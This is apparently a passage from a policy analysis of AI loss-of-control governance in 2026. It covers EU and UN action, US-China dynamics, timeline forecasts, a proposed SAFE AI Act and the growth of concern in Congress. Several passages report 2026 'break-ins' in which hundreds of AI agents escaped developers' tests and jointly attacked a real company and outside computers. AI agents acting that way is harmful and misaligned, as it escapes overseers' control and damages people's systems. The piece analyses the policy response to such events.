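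In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing a separate set of rules, for high-risk uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those rules have little to do with loss of control, but the proposal is a reminder that governments can delay rules they have already passed.

The United Nations mostly hosted discussions. Neither its scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue on AI governance can make binding rules. In September, leaders of the big AI companies appealed to the Security Council for global safeguards. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

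The United States and China matter most, and they had no binding agreement to limit frontier AI. In a September post arguing against regulation, Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Because this is Trump's summary, used to support his own argument, it is poor evidence of Chinese policy. Baird thinks China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI and that the United States should seek agreements with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would accept a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", but thought one unlikely. As long as leaders in Washington say publicly that China will race, they give Beijing little reason to expect American restraint, and neither side has much reason to hold back first.

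### How much time there may be

Whether this response is slow depends on how fast AI is advancing. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

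The project's main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, is relevant but thin. A forecast that moves so far in one update could also move back in the next. Kapoor and his colleagues expect organisations to absorb such advances slowly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. If they are right, a law that takes effect in 2028 or 2029 could still be early.

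If the AI Futures Project is right, the SAFE AI Act would probably be late. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so even if Trump signed the bill that month, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. By then AI would probably have been able to do the best researchers' work for at least six months. If Congress took all of 2027 to pass the bill, which would be quick for one so large, these measures would start in the middle of 2029.

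The emergency powers are an exception, because the Commerce Secretary would get them almost immediately. They are the most valuable part of the bill if time is short. But the Commerce Secretary works for the president, and the current president has called the danger a hoax, so the secretary might not want to use the power to halt a model.

Congress has acted at very different speeds after a shock. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It took 39 months, until December 2004, to pass the main reform of the intelligence agencies, which followed the work of the 9/11 Commission. At that slower pace, a law following the Hugging Face break-in would arrive in October 2029. Congress can move much faster, as it did with the Patriot Act, but its members agreed far more about the threat in 2001, and many people later thought that law was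 badly designed.

Companies can also gain time by delaying their own work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or less than half a day for each week of delay. The estimate relies on modelling and could be well off, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors are not bound by its decision. A delay that covered every leading developer should gain considerably more time, but would be hard to achieve without governments.

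### From forty members to a majority

The head of CeSIA counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and said that the number of worried members was doubling every five and a half months. If that rate continued, the number would reach 268, about half of Congress's 535 members, after 2.74 doublings, or about 15 months, in the autumn of 2027.

The date depends heavily on the rate. At the slower rate that CeSIA's own counts suggest, about one doubling every fourteen months, the total would not reach half of Congress until the second half of 2029. At the faster rate, it would reach two thirds of Congress, about the share needed to override a veto, only ten weeks after it reached half. Nobody familiar with Congress would expect the last hundred members to join that quickly, so growth must slow at some point.

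Even reaching half would not produce a law. Members can talk about superintelligence without political risk, and some who talk about it want America to build it first. To pass a bill, they would have to agree on specific wording, including who pays and who gets the power to say no. The bill would then have to get through committees whose chairs may oppose it, win 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid or override a presidential veto.

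The trend could speed up. Each member who speaks out makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so, and from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Another break-in, especially one with an American victim whom voters care about, might prompt many members to speak out at once.

Concern in Congress could also stall. The first members to speak were presumably the easiest to convince, and most of those who called for action in September were Democrats. If concern spreads through only one party, it will level off at about half of Congress, with too few votes in the Senate to pass a bill. Public alarm may also fade before anyone has a bill ready for a vote, as it has with many environmental problems.

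### Which predictions came true

The optimists were right that AI would give visible signals while it was still weak enough for people to stop, and that leaders would notice. They can also point to how quickly the bills became stricter. But their central claim was that leaders would take measures, and the federal measures so far are a voluntary review and a voluntary accord. Nothing that happened in 2026 tests their last claim, that the measures will be enough.

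Yudkowsky's forecast that every sign of danger would be open to dispute held up well. After hundreds of AI agents jointly attacked a real company, the president called the danger a hoax, the Speaker called it overstated, and a senior Democrat thought the man warning about it was wrong. The harder-test argument was also right about motives, since Johnson gave the race with China as his reason for refusing a moratorium. It was less accurate in suggesting that politicians would treat the subject as science fiction. A Republican and two Democrats have now drafted a bill that could stop AI from automating its own development, which almost nobody in Congress would have discussed in 2023.

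Soares could say that his expectation about warning shots has held, because Congress has passed nothing in the five months since the July break-in. But five months of inaction is weak evidence, since the American ban on gain-of-function research took six years. The events of the autumn look more like the "last-minute scramble" that Wei Dai described in 2013, though whether so little time remains depends on which forecasts are right.

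Supporters of adaptation were right that ordinary institutions would respond first. California sued, several states used disclosure rules, and the European Commission can impose fines. The first failures were also survivable, and companies and governments learned from them, as adaptation intends. But Narayanan and Kapoor were counting on slow adoption to give regulators time. The 2026 break-ins began inside the developers' own tests, before the agents had any customers, and reached strangers' computers within hours or days. Slow adoption offers no protection against that. The proposals that would address it most directly would put government testers inside the companies before a model's first internal use, but they belong to a bill whose main provisions would start 18 months after it passed.
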